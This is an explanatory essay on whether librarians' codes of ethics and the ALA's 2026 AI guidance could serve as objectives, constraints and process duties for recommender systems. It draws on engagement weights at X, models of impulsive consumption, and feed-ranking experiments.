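# Public library ethics as a specification for recommender systems

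## Recommender systems, librarians and the proposal to join them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger collection. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, video services to fill the home screen, and social media companies to decide which posts a user sees first. Many companies tune them to raise engagement, which means measured user activity such as clicks, viewing time, likes, shares and return visits. Librarians have guided people through large collections for much longer, and they work under written codes of ethics that protect readers' privacy and freedom to read. They also value chance discovery, when a reader finds a good book without looking for it. Since about 2014, a few writers and research groups have suggested that recommenders should follow the librarians' example. Acting on that suggestion requires a specification,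 a full written statement of what the system should pursue, what limits it must respect and what its operators must do.

### How a recommender arrives at a book

A library user, known as a patron, might borrow four horror novels, including *The Exorcist*, from a library that also owns *Dawn*, a post-apocalyptic science fiction novel by Octavia Butler. Whether the patron sees *Dawn* on the library's website depends on three steps, which Google calls candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking in its teaching material for developers.

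Candidate generation comes first because an elaborate model cannot examine a whole collection in the time a page takes to load. Fast, rough methods narrow the collection down; at YouTube they reduce billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A library might run several such methods side by side. One collects books that other borrowers of *The Exorcist* also borrowed, another collects books with the same subject headings, and another adds whatever is popular this month. Matching on the heading "horror" will not find *Dawn*, but matching on loan records might, if enough horror readers have borrowed it. The later steps consider only the books these methods select, so a book that all of them miss cannot be recommended.

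A model then scores each remaining candidate. Google's *Scoring*, a page of the same material, warns developers to choose carefully what the score measures, since a poor choice can favour click-bait or overly long videos. Suppose the score here is the predicted chance of a click, and *Dawn* gets 0.04 while fifty horror novels get 0.10 or more.

The last step, re-ranking, orders the list and adjusts it for goals the score left out. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommenders, reports that the scoring models usually optimize engagement measures such as click-through rate, while re-ranking accounts for diversity, fairness and the company's need to earn money. The page has ten places, so *Dawn* appears only if a re-ranking rule moves it up.

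An item's exposure is how often and how prominently a system shows it. A book ranked first has more exposure than a book ranked tenth. People click more readily on items at the top, so click counts reflect placement as well as taste. Google advises developers to score every candidate as if it were in the top position.

Recommenders also differ in the evidence they use. Collaborative filtering uses patterns in what many people chose, without using the content of the items. The term spread with Tapestry, an email filter that Xerox PARC developed in 1992, according to the primer *Recommender Systems* (2023). *Regret Guarantees for Item-Item Collaborative Filtering* (2015) gives the example that if 90 per cent of users agree on two items, the system may recommend the second to someone who likes the first. Content-based recommendation uses descriptions of the items, such as subject, author or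 tone, so it can suggest a book that nobody has borrowed yet. Item-to-item recommendation lists items similar to a given item, such as the related titles under a catalogue record. The similarity may come from loans or from descriptions. Every user sees the same list, so the system needs no profile of the person looking at the page. Booklens, the recommender of the Danish public libraries, works this way, as *Bias in book recommendation* (Daniil, 2026) explains.

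Collaborative filtering is prone to popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to show already popular items more than their share. Daniil and Hollink, researchers at the Dutch research institute CWI, describe how this bias can reinforce itself. The system over-recommends items that many people have already consumed, which makes them more popular still, regardless of whether anyone liked them. This is a problem for libraries because most of their books reach very few patrons, as *Content-Based Book Recommending Using Learning for Text Categorization* pointed out in describing an early book recommender, and loan records contain almost no information about such books. That recommender used content instead, and its designers presented it as a continuation of the help that librarians give readers.

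### Objectives, constraints and process duties

A principle such as "widen people's reading" can enter a recommender in more than one way, and the choice changes what the patron sees.

It can be part of the objective, the quantity the builders want the system to maximize. The horror reader's library might add a bonus of 0.05 to any book outside the patron's usual genre. *Dawn* then rises from 0.04 to 0.09 and still ranks below fifty horror novels. A larger bonus would get it onto the page, but each part of an objective can be traded off against the others, so a high enough predicted chance of a click will always outweigh the bonus.

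A constraint is a condition that the system must meet even if this lowers its score on the objective. If two of the ten places must go to books from other genres, *Dawn* competes for them only with other books from outside horror, so no horror novel can push it out. But constraints are rigid. A patron who wants only horror gets eight horror suggestions instead of ten, and if a designer adds too many constraints, there may be no list that satisfies them all.

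A process duty applies to the people who run a system and does not change its ranking formula. For example, a library might promise to count, twice a year, how often its recommender shows patrons anything outside their usual genres, and to publish the result. The promise affects recommendations only if somebody reads the count and acts on it. CWI's *Dashboard to expose bias in library AI systems* describes a project in which researchers and software companies are building a tool for this sort of work. The tool will analyse loans and recommended lists for bias against particular groups of authors, so that libraries can inspect what their systems do.

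### What librarians do that resembles recommending

Librarians choose which books the library holds, a form of candidate generation that takes place over years. They then classify the books and shelve them by subject. Every visitor who finds one book on beekeeping sees the same others beside it, so the shelf works as a content-based item-to-item recommender. These older methods have their own biases. Daniil cites research that found Library of Congress subject headings served African American studies poorly, and other work that traces a Eurocentric structure in the Dewey Decimal Classification. A recommender that uses subject headings or past loans inherits such biases.

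Readers' advisory is the library service most like a personalized recommender. Staff suggest books after talking with a reader or, nowadays, after reading a web form. They try to match a book's "appeal", their term for the qualities of the reading experience, such as whether it is leisurely or romantic. In *Reading for Democratic Citizenship*, Lawrence (2019) examined what the profession thinks this service is for and named the dominant theory the pure preference satisfaction model. Under this theory, advisors should satisfy readers' existing tastes without judging them or trying to change them. Its supporters reason that people who enjoy their books read more, and that reading is good in itself. Another argument for it is political. Duncan Smith, co-founder of the book database NoveList, held that judging which books serve the highest purpose does not suit a profession with democratic ideals.

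Some of what librarians do in practice does not fit the theory. Lawrence, a real counterpart to the horror reader above, asked the Brooklyn Public Library's BookMatch service for fast-paced, character-driven horror and named *The Exorcist* and three other novels as favourites. One of the ten titles a librarian sent back was *Dawn*, with a note admitting that it was technically science fiction, though chilling. Lawrence could not establish why the librarian chose it. Perhaps the librarian had just read it, or wanted to nudge a reader out of a habit, or had noticed that white men wrote all four favourites and white authors wrote the other nine suggestions. One email proves little about a profession, but Lawrence also points to advisors who set quotas for their displays or run reading challenges that encourage patrons to read outside their preferences.

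The gap between the theory and practice of librarianship affects what a specification must cover. A recommender system based on the theory would predict what a person will enjoy and supply it, which is close to what commercial services say they offer. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) takes roughly this view of the librarian in its model of a search engine that works out what people want and provides it without judgement. If the system is based on the practice instead, its designer has to specify how far it may depart from a request, and on whose authority.

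### Amazon, the librarian and the second suggestion

The popular version of the proposal starts with practice. In June 2014 David Weinberger, then at Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, described a hypothetical case on a panel at the Aspen Ideas Festival. He retold it in *Amazon vs. The Librarians! The Fight of the Century!* (Weinberger, 2014), written for the magazine KMWorld. In the example, Amazon notices that people who have read the thriller *Gone Girl* tend to buy books with blue covers. It recommends blue books without knowing why the pattern exists, because it wants to sell as many books as it can. A librarian would suggest a book much like *Gone Girl* and then one that stretches the reader a little. For the second book, Weinberger's example, which he thought of only after the panel, was the 1950s novelist Patricia Highsmith.

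Andrew McAfee, a fellow panellist and a friend, replied that he would take Amazon's algorithmic recommendation any day. Weinberger reports no argument for this preference but concedes the best one himself, that Amazon's algorithms cover more books than any person could. He objects that a seller's interests only partly overlap with its customers'. A seller wants customers to be pleased with their purchases, but it will sell a reader a thirty-fifth western, whereas he thinks a librarian cares whether the reader's horizons widen. He cares about whose interests the recommender serves, and a machine could serve the right ones.

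Weinberger's example is weak evidence about librarians. He invented the librarian as well as the blue covers, and Lawrence's account suggests that many in the profession would reject the second suggestion, at least on paper. Having the right owner also doesn't guarantee that a recommender has the right objective. Weinberger's laboratory had built a library browser that, by default, ranked books by how much the Harvard community used them. No seller profits from such a ranking, but it puts the most used books first and does nothing to make neglected ones easier to find.

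Five years later, in *The Social Life of Noise* (Online Searcher, 2019), Weinberger came closer to a rule. He proposed that for every four titles Amazon takes from the top of its list of likely purchases, it could take one from further down. He suggested looking among books that few buyers of a given title bought but that those few rated highly. The one-in-five rule is a constraint in the sense above, and a programmer could add it to the re-ranking step in an afternoon. It does not specify which of the thousands of titles further down should be chosen.

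### From professional codes to programs

Weinberger appealed to what librarians are like, whereas Martijn van Otterlo, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, turned to their written codes of ethics. People who want software to act on human values usually try to have it learn them from examples. *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes* (van Otterlo, 2017) argues that archivists and librarians have already agreed on many of their values and published them in these codes. It concludes that designers should translate the codes into executable rules and leave only the details to learning. The code would then act as a "moral contract between human and machine", a phrase that *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (van Otterlo, 2018) made the centre of a research plan.

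In his worked example, four invented researchers want to be the first to publish from two archive documents. Making an impact is worth 100 points with the document about Area 51 and 1 point with the one about stamps. The program estimates each person's chance of making an impact from academic standing and the size of their social network. It then looks for the assignment with the highest expected total, where each document goes to one person and nobody gets both. Carol, with a chance of 0.92, receives the Area 51 document, and Ann, with 0.91, receives the one about stamps, for an expected total of 92 + 0.91 = 92.91 points.

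The program's merit is that anyone can read it and see why Carol won. Van Otterlo himself asks where the numbers come from. When he re-estimates the chances from a handful of made-up cases, Area 51 goes to Dan instead, even though the rules are the same. The values of 100 and 1 do not come from a code of ethics either. Under the archivists' code he cites, everyone should have access, while the program gives the better document to whoever will attract more attention with it. The example shows that a program's values can be stated openly, but a code of ethics still has to be translated into a program. Van Otterlo lists that translation and the choice of code among the open problems.

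Dutch researchers took up the work from the library's side. The KB, the national library of the Netherlands, had published seven principles for the use of AI in libraries in *AI in Libraries* (2020). From February 2022 to January 2026, it partnered with CWI on the project described in CWI's *Responsible Recommenders in the Public Library*. In *Ethical Recommenders in the Public Library Sector*, Daniil (2022) asks whether a recommender in a library's lending system serves the library's social responsibility and purpose, focusing mainly on inclusivity. Cultural AI Lab's project description, *Responsible Recommenders in the Public Library Sector*, sets the task of translating such values into machine-readable criteria and metrics.

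The library also had practical reasons. Staff told Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (*Diversity of What?*, 2024) that they wanted to increase both the number of readers and the amount people read, and that the recommender in the library's app was not very useful, partly because of how the library organized its metadata. The project's broad aim narrowed over the four years. Daniil's thesis concentrates on bias, mainly on how popularity bias affects authors of different nationalities, and its research questions do not cover privacy or intellectual freedom.

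Others have proposed related ideas. *For an ethics of personalized recommendation at the French National Library* describes the library's ongoing work on ethical principles for a recommender in its digital collection, Gallica. Huang and Liem (2022), in *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts*, want designers of recommenders and search engines to learn from museum curators. But work for libraries does not always start from library values. Wilten, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Diversification of Multi-Carousel Book Recommendation*, built a method to diversify suggestions in public library catalogues, and they justify diversity as a way to keep users engaged.

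Only some parts of the proposal, therefore, have been argued for in print. Van Otterlo has argued that professional codes should become executable rules, the Dutch programme that library values should become metrics, and Weinberger that a commercial bookseller could make room for books that stretch the reader. None of them goes through a librarians' code clause by clause and says what each clause would require of a ranking. Nor do they argue that such a code should bind a shop or a video service as a whole, though Weinberger implies it when he holds Amazon to a librarian's standard. It is still unsettled whether the codes and the tradition of chance discovery can serve as explicit objectives for recommenders in place of engagement, or whether most of their content belongs in constraints and process duties.

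## Optimizing for engagement: how it works and what it does

Library values would have to replace, or share room with, an objective that companies often build as a weighted sum. For every item that survives candidate generation, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions, such as liking the item, passing it on or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and lists the items in order of their totals:

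score = Σ wₐ × P(a)

P(a) is the predicted probability of action a, and wₐ is the weight the company has set for it. The weight is positive for actions the company wants and negative for actions it wants to avoid.

### What the weights do at X

In the recommendation code that the social network X, formerly Twitter, released in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. An early 2026 version, documented by Mintlify, included the weighted sum but not the weights. X added them in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

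The company often adjusts the weights. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, listed those of early December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. A like has a weight of 0.708, a click 0.274, a new follow 4 and copying the link 20. Marking a post "not interested" has a weight of −55.72, and reporting it −234.

Suppose the system has to rank two posts for one user, a review of a novel and a thread mocking the novelist. The example uses invented probabilities and X's weights, and it leaves out the other actions.

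| Action | Weight | Review: chance | Review: points | Mocking thread: chance | Mocking thread: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 10% | 0.071 | 6% | 0.042 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 1.5% | 0.300 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.1% | −0.056 | 0.4% | −0.223 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Score | | | 0.115 | | 0.096 |

The review narrowly outscores the thread. In August, however, the weight for "not interested" was only −43.2. Restoring only that weight gives the review 0.128 and the thread 0.146, so the thread comes first. The model's predictions about the user are the same in both cases, but the company changed its judgement of how much a user's annoyance should count against other people's chance of receiving the link.

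These weights apply to the predicted probability of each action, not to counts of past actions. After the August release, some users divided the weight of a report, 234, by the weight of a like, then 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a walk through the code, explains that reports need a large weight because they are so rare that their tiny predicted probability would otherwise never affect the order.

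X then reduces the summed score of some posts. According to the same walk-through, an author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent, while posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent. These discounts encourage variety but do not guarantee it.

Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes, and Mick found one switch missing from it. Still, the release shows that an engagement objective can include more than time spent, such as complaints. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 version because it lets users teach the system what they do not want.

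### When people consume more than they want

A weighted sum of this kind treats what people do as evidence of what they want. The companies have reason to doubt this. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, quotes his note.

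In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) criticise their field for also taking logged behaviour as the truth about preferences, and for usually testing a recommender by whether it can find items that users already found. A recommender gets no credit in such a test for suggesting a good book that the user never came across. If a library tested its recommender on past loans, recommending *Dawn* would count as an error for every horror reader who had not borrowed it, including those who would have loved it.

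The most exact account of how people's behaviour can differ from their preferences is a mathematical model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a well-meaning party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. The platform in the model also tries to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

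Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at items one after another. With probability p, the "moreishness" of the content, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. For every item, it gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

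A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the user would like to leave but keeps going on impulse, for p/(1 − p) further items. Adding the two gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, a user looks at 10 items and gains 5 units of benefit if the content is not moreish at all (p = 0). If the platform raises p to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items and the benefit falls to 1. The platform could also have reached 14 items by keeping p at zero and offering content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, with q at about 0.93, which would have raised the benefit to 7. Because the session length is the same in both cases, a platform that measures only length cannot tell whether it has helped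 its users or left them worse off.

If p rises a little further, to five sixths, the user stays for 15 items and gains nothing. Beyond that point, the reflective self decides not to visit. Engagement therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

Whether engagement is a good guide to what benefits users depends on the content a platform has to offer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it either is more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They also prove that if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit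 possible. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. In intermediate cases, moreishness and value rise together, and engagement is a good guide only up to a point.

The model does not identify which feeds people value and which they just find hard to stop watching. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. A library app that ranked audiobooks by hours listened could also mistake heavy use for value. The model also assumes that people's real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection, which someone who enjoys an idle evening of videos might dispute.

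### What happened when researchers compared feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues put such questions to 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

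They reported the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings vary; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). The engagement feed's tweets also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the political tweets in the engagement feed 0.18 lower than those in the chronological feed.

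Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the engagement feed, by 0.06, although for political tweets it gave them less of what they said they wanted. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed.

Milli and colleagues also built each person a new feed from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty the person had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side. Each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, about half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so the experiment is weak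 evidence of what a platform could do with its full supply. Still, it suggests that asking people what they want may not broaden what they read.

The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one moment. Field experiments, which change what people see while they use a platform normally, give more mixed evidence about lasting effects. In a 2023 study that Milli and colleagues discuss, Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for up to three months and found no significant change in hostility between political camps. In a study published in Nature in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to either a chronological feed or an engagement feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the engagement feed became more active and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues. Moving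 people the other way did not produce the opposite shift, probably because the engagement feed had led users to follow new accounts, which stayed in their feeds after the ranking was gone. A chronological feed therefore doesn't show exactly what people would have chosen by themselves.

Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking objective in an experiment published in Science in November 2025. For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved them down for some participants and up for others. Those who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Rates of liking and reposting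 did not change significantly. Moehring and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work, with other research, as evidence that a platform can rank for different values with a low to moderate loss of engagement.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from political posts on one social network, and a list of novels doesn't provoke partisan anger in the same way. The narrower lesson for libraries is that a small change to the ranking can alter how people feel within days, and engagement figures may not show it.

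### Long-term user value

In *Better Feeds*, Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms optimize for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that fit people's considered, forward-looking preferences and help them achieve what they aspire to. Sixteen researchers and former industry staff wrote the report and support its guidance as a group, though not every member agrees with every part.

The report recommends keeping engagement signals but relying more on signals that are deliberate and clear. Writing a long comment or bookmarking an article takes more thought than tapping a like, and a survey answer is clearer than a pause in scrolling. Few people fill in surveys, but a platform can train a model on the answers it has to predict how everyone else would respond. The predicted probability that a user would call a post worth their time can then become another term in the weighted sum.

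Moehring and colleagues call the choice between engagement feeds and chronological feeds a false one. There are many other designs, including rankings that favour posts which people from opposing groups both approve of. Several American states have considered or passed laws that favour chronological order, which is easy to understand and needs no prediction. But it rewards whoever posts most often. Studies that Moehring and colleagues review found that it can also expose people to more abuse and more untrustworthy sources, and many users go back to the ranked feed if they can. Chronological order makes no sense for a service such as Netflix, and it would be little use in a library, where the latest arrival is seldom the book a patron needs.

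Most of the report's recommendations for platforms are process duties. Platforms should publish their weights and the measures they use to judge long-term value and their own product teams. They should let users choose between recommenders, including at least one that serves long-term value. They should also run holdout experiments, which exempt a group of users from design changes for at least twelve months, to see the effects of those changes over time. Jonathan Stray, a member of the group, has since put user choice into practice with the researcher Renée DiResta. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) introduce MySky, their feed for the social network Bluesky. Users can see how the feed works and change it.

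The report defines its objective loosely, letting each platform decide how to measure long-term value. It relies on publication and outside audits to guard against self-serving choices. It also judges a recommender mainly by the individual user's aspirations, so someone who still wants only horror after careful reflection would get only horror. A librarian who thinks patrons should come across other books would need a further argument for recommending them.

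### The same dispute in libraries

Librarians have had a similar argument about loans for decades. Public libraries count circulation, the number of items they lend, and cite it when they ask for money. A loan, like a click, is easy to record but ambiguous. It shows that somebody took a book home, but not whether they finished it or were glad to have read it.

Baltimore County Public Library in Maryland went furthest in treating circulation as the measure of success. Under its director Charles Robinson, it bought popular titles in large numbers and discarded books that did not circulate. Nora Rawlinson, who headed book selection, explained the policy in a 1981 Library Journal article titled "Give 'Em What They Want!". The case for the policy is democratic. Taxpayers pay for the library, a librarian's taste has no special authority over theirs, and a fine book that nobody borrows takes up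 space that another could use. Lawrence found the same reasoning in readers' advisory, where librarians suggest books rather than buy them.

Murray C. Bob, who ran a library system in western New York, answered in the same magazine a year later with "The Case for Quality Book Selection". Defenders of quality selection can point out that publishers create much of the demand for books through advertising, and that patrons cannot ask for a book they have never heard of. A library that buys according to past loans also limits future loans to similar books, which is popularity bias at the level of the whole collection. Bookshops already sell the bestsellers, so public money is arguably better spent on books that only a library will keep.

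The difficulty with selecting books for quality is deciding who defines it. A selector who overrules the public may simply prefer the books that educated people of her own background enjoy. Moehring and colleagues note that platforms that want to rank by quality face the same obstacle, because the people affected do not always agree on which values a design should promote.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that loans deserve somewhat more trust than clicks. Borrowing a book takes a decision and often a trip, so people usually reflect before doing it, and few borrow novel after novel because they cannot stop. But the concern about unfamiliar books remains, because it does not depend on anyone acting on impulse.

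Librarians also tried something like the platforms' surveys. *Output Measures for Public Libraries*, a 1982 American Library Association manual, told libraries to count loans and to ask visitors whether they had found what they came for. The share who said yes was the library's "fill rate". Unlike loan counts, it can show when patrons borrow something else because the book they wanted was not there. But it counts a patron who wants horror and finds it as a complete success, regardless of what else the library could have offered her.

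## What the librarians' codes say and what kind of requirement each clause is

Librarians' professional codes list commitments, written mainly with people in mind. They set no numerical targets, such as a fill rate or a circulation figure. A designer who wants a recommender to follow the codes has to decide whether each commitment is an objective, a constraint or a process duty.

### The four documents

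The American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for librarians in the United States, adopted its Code of Ethics in 1939 and last amended it in June 2021. The current text, in the ALA's policy manual (ALA, 2026), has a preamble and nine principles. In the preamble, librarians acknowledge that they "significantly influence or control" how information is selected, organized and passed on. Recommender systems have the same kind of influence, which is a good reason to consult the code.

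The ninth principle, added in 2021, commits librarians to dismantle biases, confront inequity, enhance diversity and inclusion, and advance racial and social justice. The means it lists include allocating resources and spaces, and a place near the top of a recommended list is arguably such a resource. ALA's council passed the principle unanimously, according to American Libraries, the association's magazine.

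ALA's *Library Bill of Rights*, also from 1939, sets policies for libraries as institutions. Under it, libraries should provide material presenting all points of view and should not exclude works because of their creators' origin, background or views. In January 2019, ALA added an article on privacy, quoted in its *New Library Bill of Rights Provision Recognizes and Defends Library Users' Privacy* (2019). The article tells libraries to safeguard "all library use data", which would include the loan records that collaborative filtering needs.

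The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) wrote its code for librarians everywhere and as a model for national associations. Canada's library federation adopted the whole text in 2018 (CFLA-FCAB, 2026). IFLA's code is more specific than ALA's on some points. Under it, librarians should make sure that user data "is not shared beyond the original transaction" and publish their policies for selecting, organizing and providing information (IFLA, 2012).

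None of these three texts mentions recommenders. Kautonen and Gasparini, in *Research Libraries Approaching Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, compared IFLA's code with the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on AI. The two documents agreed on privacy, openness and diversity, but IFLA's code had nothing on technical systems or whether anyone could audit them.

ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* fills much of that gap. Its adopted introduction names recommender systems and defines AI to include software that ranks or recommends. The introduction to ALA's April draft (ALA, 2026) named only generative and agentic AI and took its definition of AI from a dictionary. ALA's council adopted the guidance on June 28, 2026, by 114 votes to none, with three abstentions (American Libraries, *Council II*, 2026).

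### Sorting the clauses

The table sorts the clauses that bear most directly on recommendation. The last column gives one plausible reading of each clause, since only the guidance addresses recommenders.

| Clause | Source | Kind | What it would mean for a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | ALA code, principle 3; IFLA code | Constraint | Limits on which data the system uses and who receives them |
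| Resistance to censorship | ALA code, principle 2; ALA Bill of Rights | Constraint | No book disappears from the lists because of its viewpoint |
| Equitable service | ALA code, principle 1; IFLA code | Constraint | The system serves every group of patrons adequately |
| No advancement of private interests | ALA code, principle 6; IFLA code | Constraint | No paid placement and no weight for a vendor's profit |
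| Non-personalized access paths | 2026 guidance | Constraint | Catalogue search and subject browsing remain available |
| Opt-out | 2026 guidance | Constraint, "when possible" | Patrons can use the library without the recommender |
| Personal convictions kept apart from duty | ALA code, principle 7; IFLA code | Process duty | Staff do not set weights to promote their own beliefs |
| Published policies | IFLA code | Process duty | The library publishes its rules for ranking |
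| Audits of ranking | 2026 guidance | Process duty | Staff check regularly whose books the system hides |
| Staff power to override | 2026 guidance | Process duty | Staff can reject a recommendation |
| "Highest level of service" | ALA code, principle 1 | Objective, undefined | More useful lists are better |
| "Most balanced access" achievable | IFLA code | Objective, undefined | More balanced lists are better |
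| Greater diversity and inclusion | ALA code, principle 9 | Objective, undefined | More diverse lists are better |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The rule about personal convictions could count as a constraint, but it concerns the motives of whoever sets the weights, and nobody can determine those motives from a list of books. The clauses on access paths and opting out constrain the library's website as a whole rather than the ranking formula.

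Ten of the thirteen clauses are constraints or process duties. The constraints rule out some bad lists, but they do not help a designer choose among the lists that remain. For example, a recommender that drew ten books at random from the library's catalogue for each patron would need no personal data, exclude no viewpoint and earn nobody a profit. Staff could audit it, override it and publish its only rule. Yet it would be nearly useless to the horror reader who might have enjoyed *Dawn*.

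The last three clauses could do that, since each describes something a library can have more or less of, but none comes with a measure. Librarians who only want to satisfy readers' tastes and those who also include a book outside those tastes would both say they provide the "highest level of service". A list could be balanced between political views, genres, or old and new books. Diversity is easier to count once a library decides whose diversity it means, but the principle covers staff, collections and services together.

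ALA comes closest to naming measures in its interpretation of equity, one of the association's core values. It advises libraries that circulation "is not the sole measure of value" and suggests that they also consider use inside the building, relevance to the community and representation. Written as a formula, this would be a weighted sum of four terms, but ALA does not specify the weights.

### What the 2026 guidance requires

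ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* applies to AI features inside catalogues and discovery systems as well as to separate products. A library that never meant to buy a recommender may therefore have to review one that arrived in a vendor's update. The guidance treats delaying, refusing or removing such a feature as a legitimate professional decision.

In the section on intellectual freedom, ALA warns that automated systems can threaten that freedom when they hide how they rank information, or when they "optimize engagement at the expense of attention, reflection, and independent judgment". ALA offers no evidence for the warning about engagement, which covers only systems that sacrifice those qualities to raise it. The concern is broader than user satisfaction, since a feed could leave people content and still give them little occasion to think for themselves.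 The guidance does not propose reflection or independent judgement as a new objective, and neither would be easy to measure from a log of clicks.

Most of the rest of ALA's guidance is about how libraries should supervise these systems. Staff should review ranking and recommendation features when they first install them, after major changes and on a regular schedule. They should look for patterns that make particular topics, authors, viewpoints, languages or communities less visible. If a vendor refuses access, they should record that and examine whatever evidence they have, such as the lists themselves and complaints from patrons. Every ranking makes some books less visible than others, so an auditor needs a standard of comparison. ALA does not provide one or say how much lost visibility is too much.

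Libraries should also keep "predictable, transparent, non-personalized, and explainable" ways of finding material, such as searching for a known title, browsing by subject or reading a chronological list. This clause is unusually easy to check, because anyone can test whether a patron can reach the beekeeping books without the recommender.

The guidance is less consistent about consent. One passage says that users should be able to opt out "when possible", and the appendix recommends an opt-out for any AI-enabled service. But the privacy section says an "opt-in" model is preferable, and the closing advice is to obtain informed consent before introducing AI tools for patrons. An opt-out recommender starts with everyone's data except that of people who object, while an opt-in one may have too few loan records to find useful patterns. The guidance also says that staff should not enter borrowing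 or reading histories into an AI system unless the library has formally approved it for that use after privacy and security reviews, which directly affects collaborative filtering.

Staff should have the authority to override recommendations that seem "arbitrary, inaccurate, or unreasonable". It is unclear whether this covers a list of ten competent horror novels that a librarian merely finds narrow. Patrons also have a right to know why an automated system made a decision that affected them. Item-to-item recommendation can easily meet this requirement ("borrowers of this book also borrowed that one"), but a complex scoring model may not have an explanation that a patron could follow.

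The rule most relevant to the whole proposal, which appears under the heading of labour, is that libraries should not replace readers' advisory, reference work, teaching or community support with recommenders or chatbots. ALA argues that these services need empathy and judgement, and that librarians can lose their jobs or skills to automation. It does not argue that software suggests worse books. Chip McAuley, who co-chaired the working group behind the guidance, told American Libraries in *How ALA's AI Guidance Came Together* (2026) that AI should only be a tool and should never replace a library worker.

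The rule still allows a recommender. ALA accepts that AI can assist with parts of readers' advisory, so a library could offer automatic suggestions on its website while keeping a librarian at the desk. It could not justify closing the desk because the suggestions were good. A small library that never had an advisor is in a different position, because its recommender would replace nobody.

### Serendipity is missing from the codes

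ALA's code, IFLA's code, the Library Bill of Rights and the 2026 guidance do not mention serendipity, which is finding something both useful and unexpected. The guidance comes closest by supporting subject-based browsing, which gives patrons a chance to come across unfamiliar books, but it does not call for making such finds more frequent.

Some other passages also encourage serendipity. IFLA wants librarians to publicize their collections so that people know what is available. ALA's interpretation of intellectual freedom has library workers encourage people to "cultivate curiosity". But IFLA also tells librarians to organize content so that users can find the information they need. This assumes that users already have a need in mind, while serendipity matters most when they do not.

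The value comes instead from how libraries work, especially from open shelves arranged by subject. Where the shelves are closed, a reader has to ask the staff for a book, usually by author or title, and sees only what she requested. Weinberger's second suggestion appealed to the same tradition of chance discovery.

The codes have no clause about serendipity, so a library that shows a horror reader only horror does not violate them on that point. A designer who makes serendipity an objective therefore cannot cite a professional code for it and has to rely on library tradition and on evidence that readers benefit. The codes also give no guidance on how much to give up for it.

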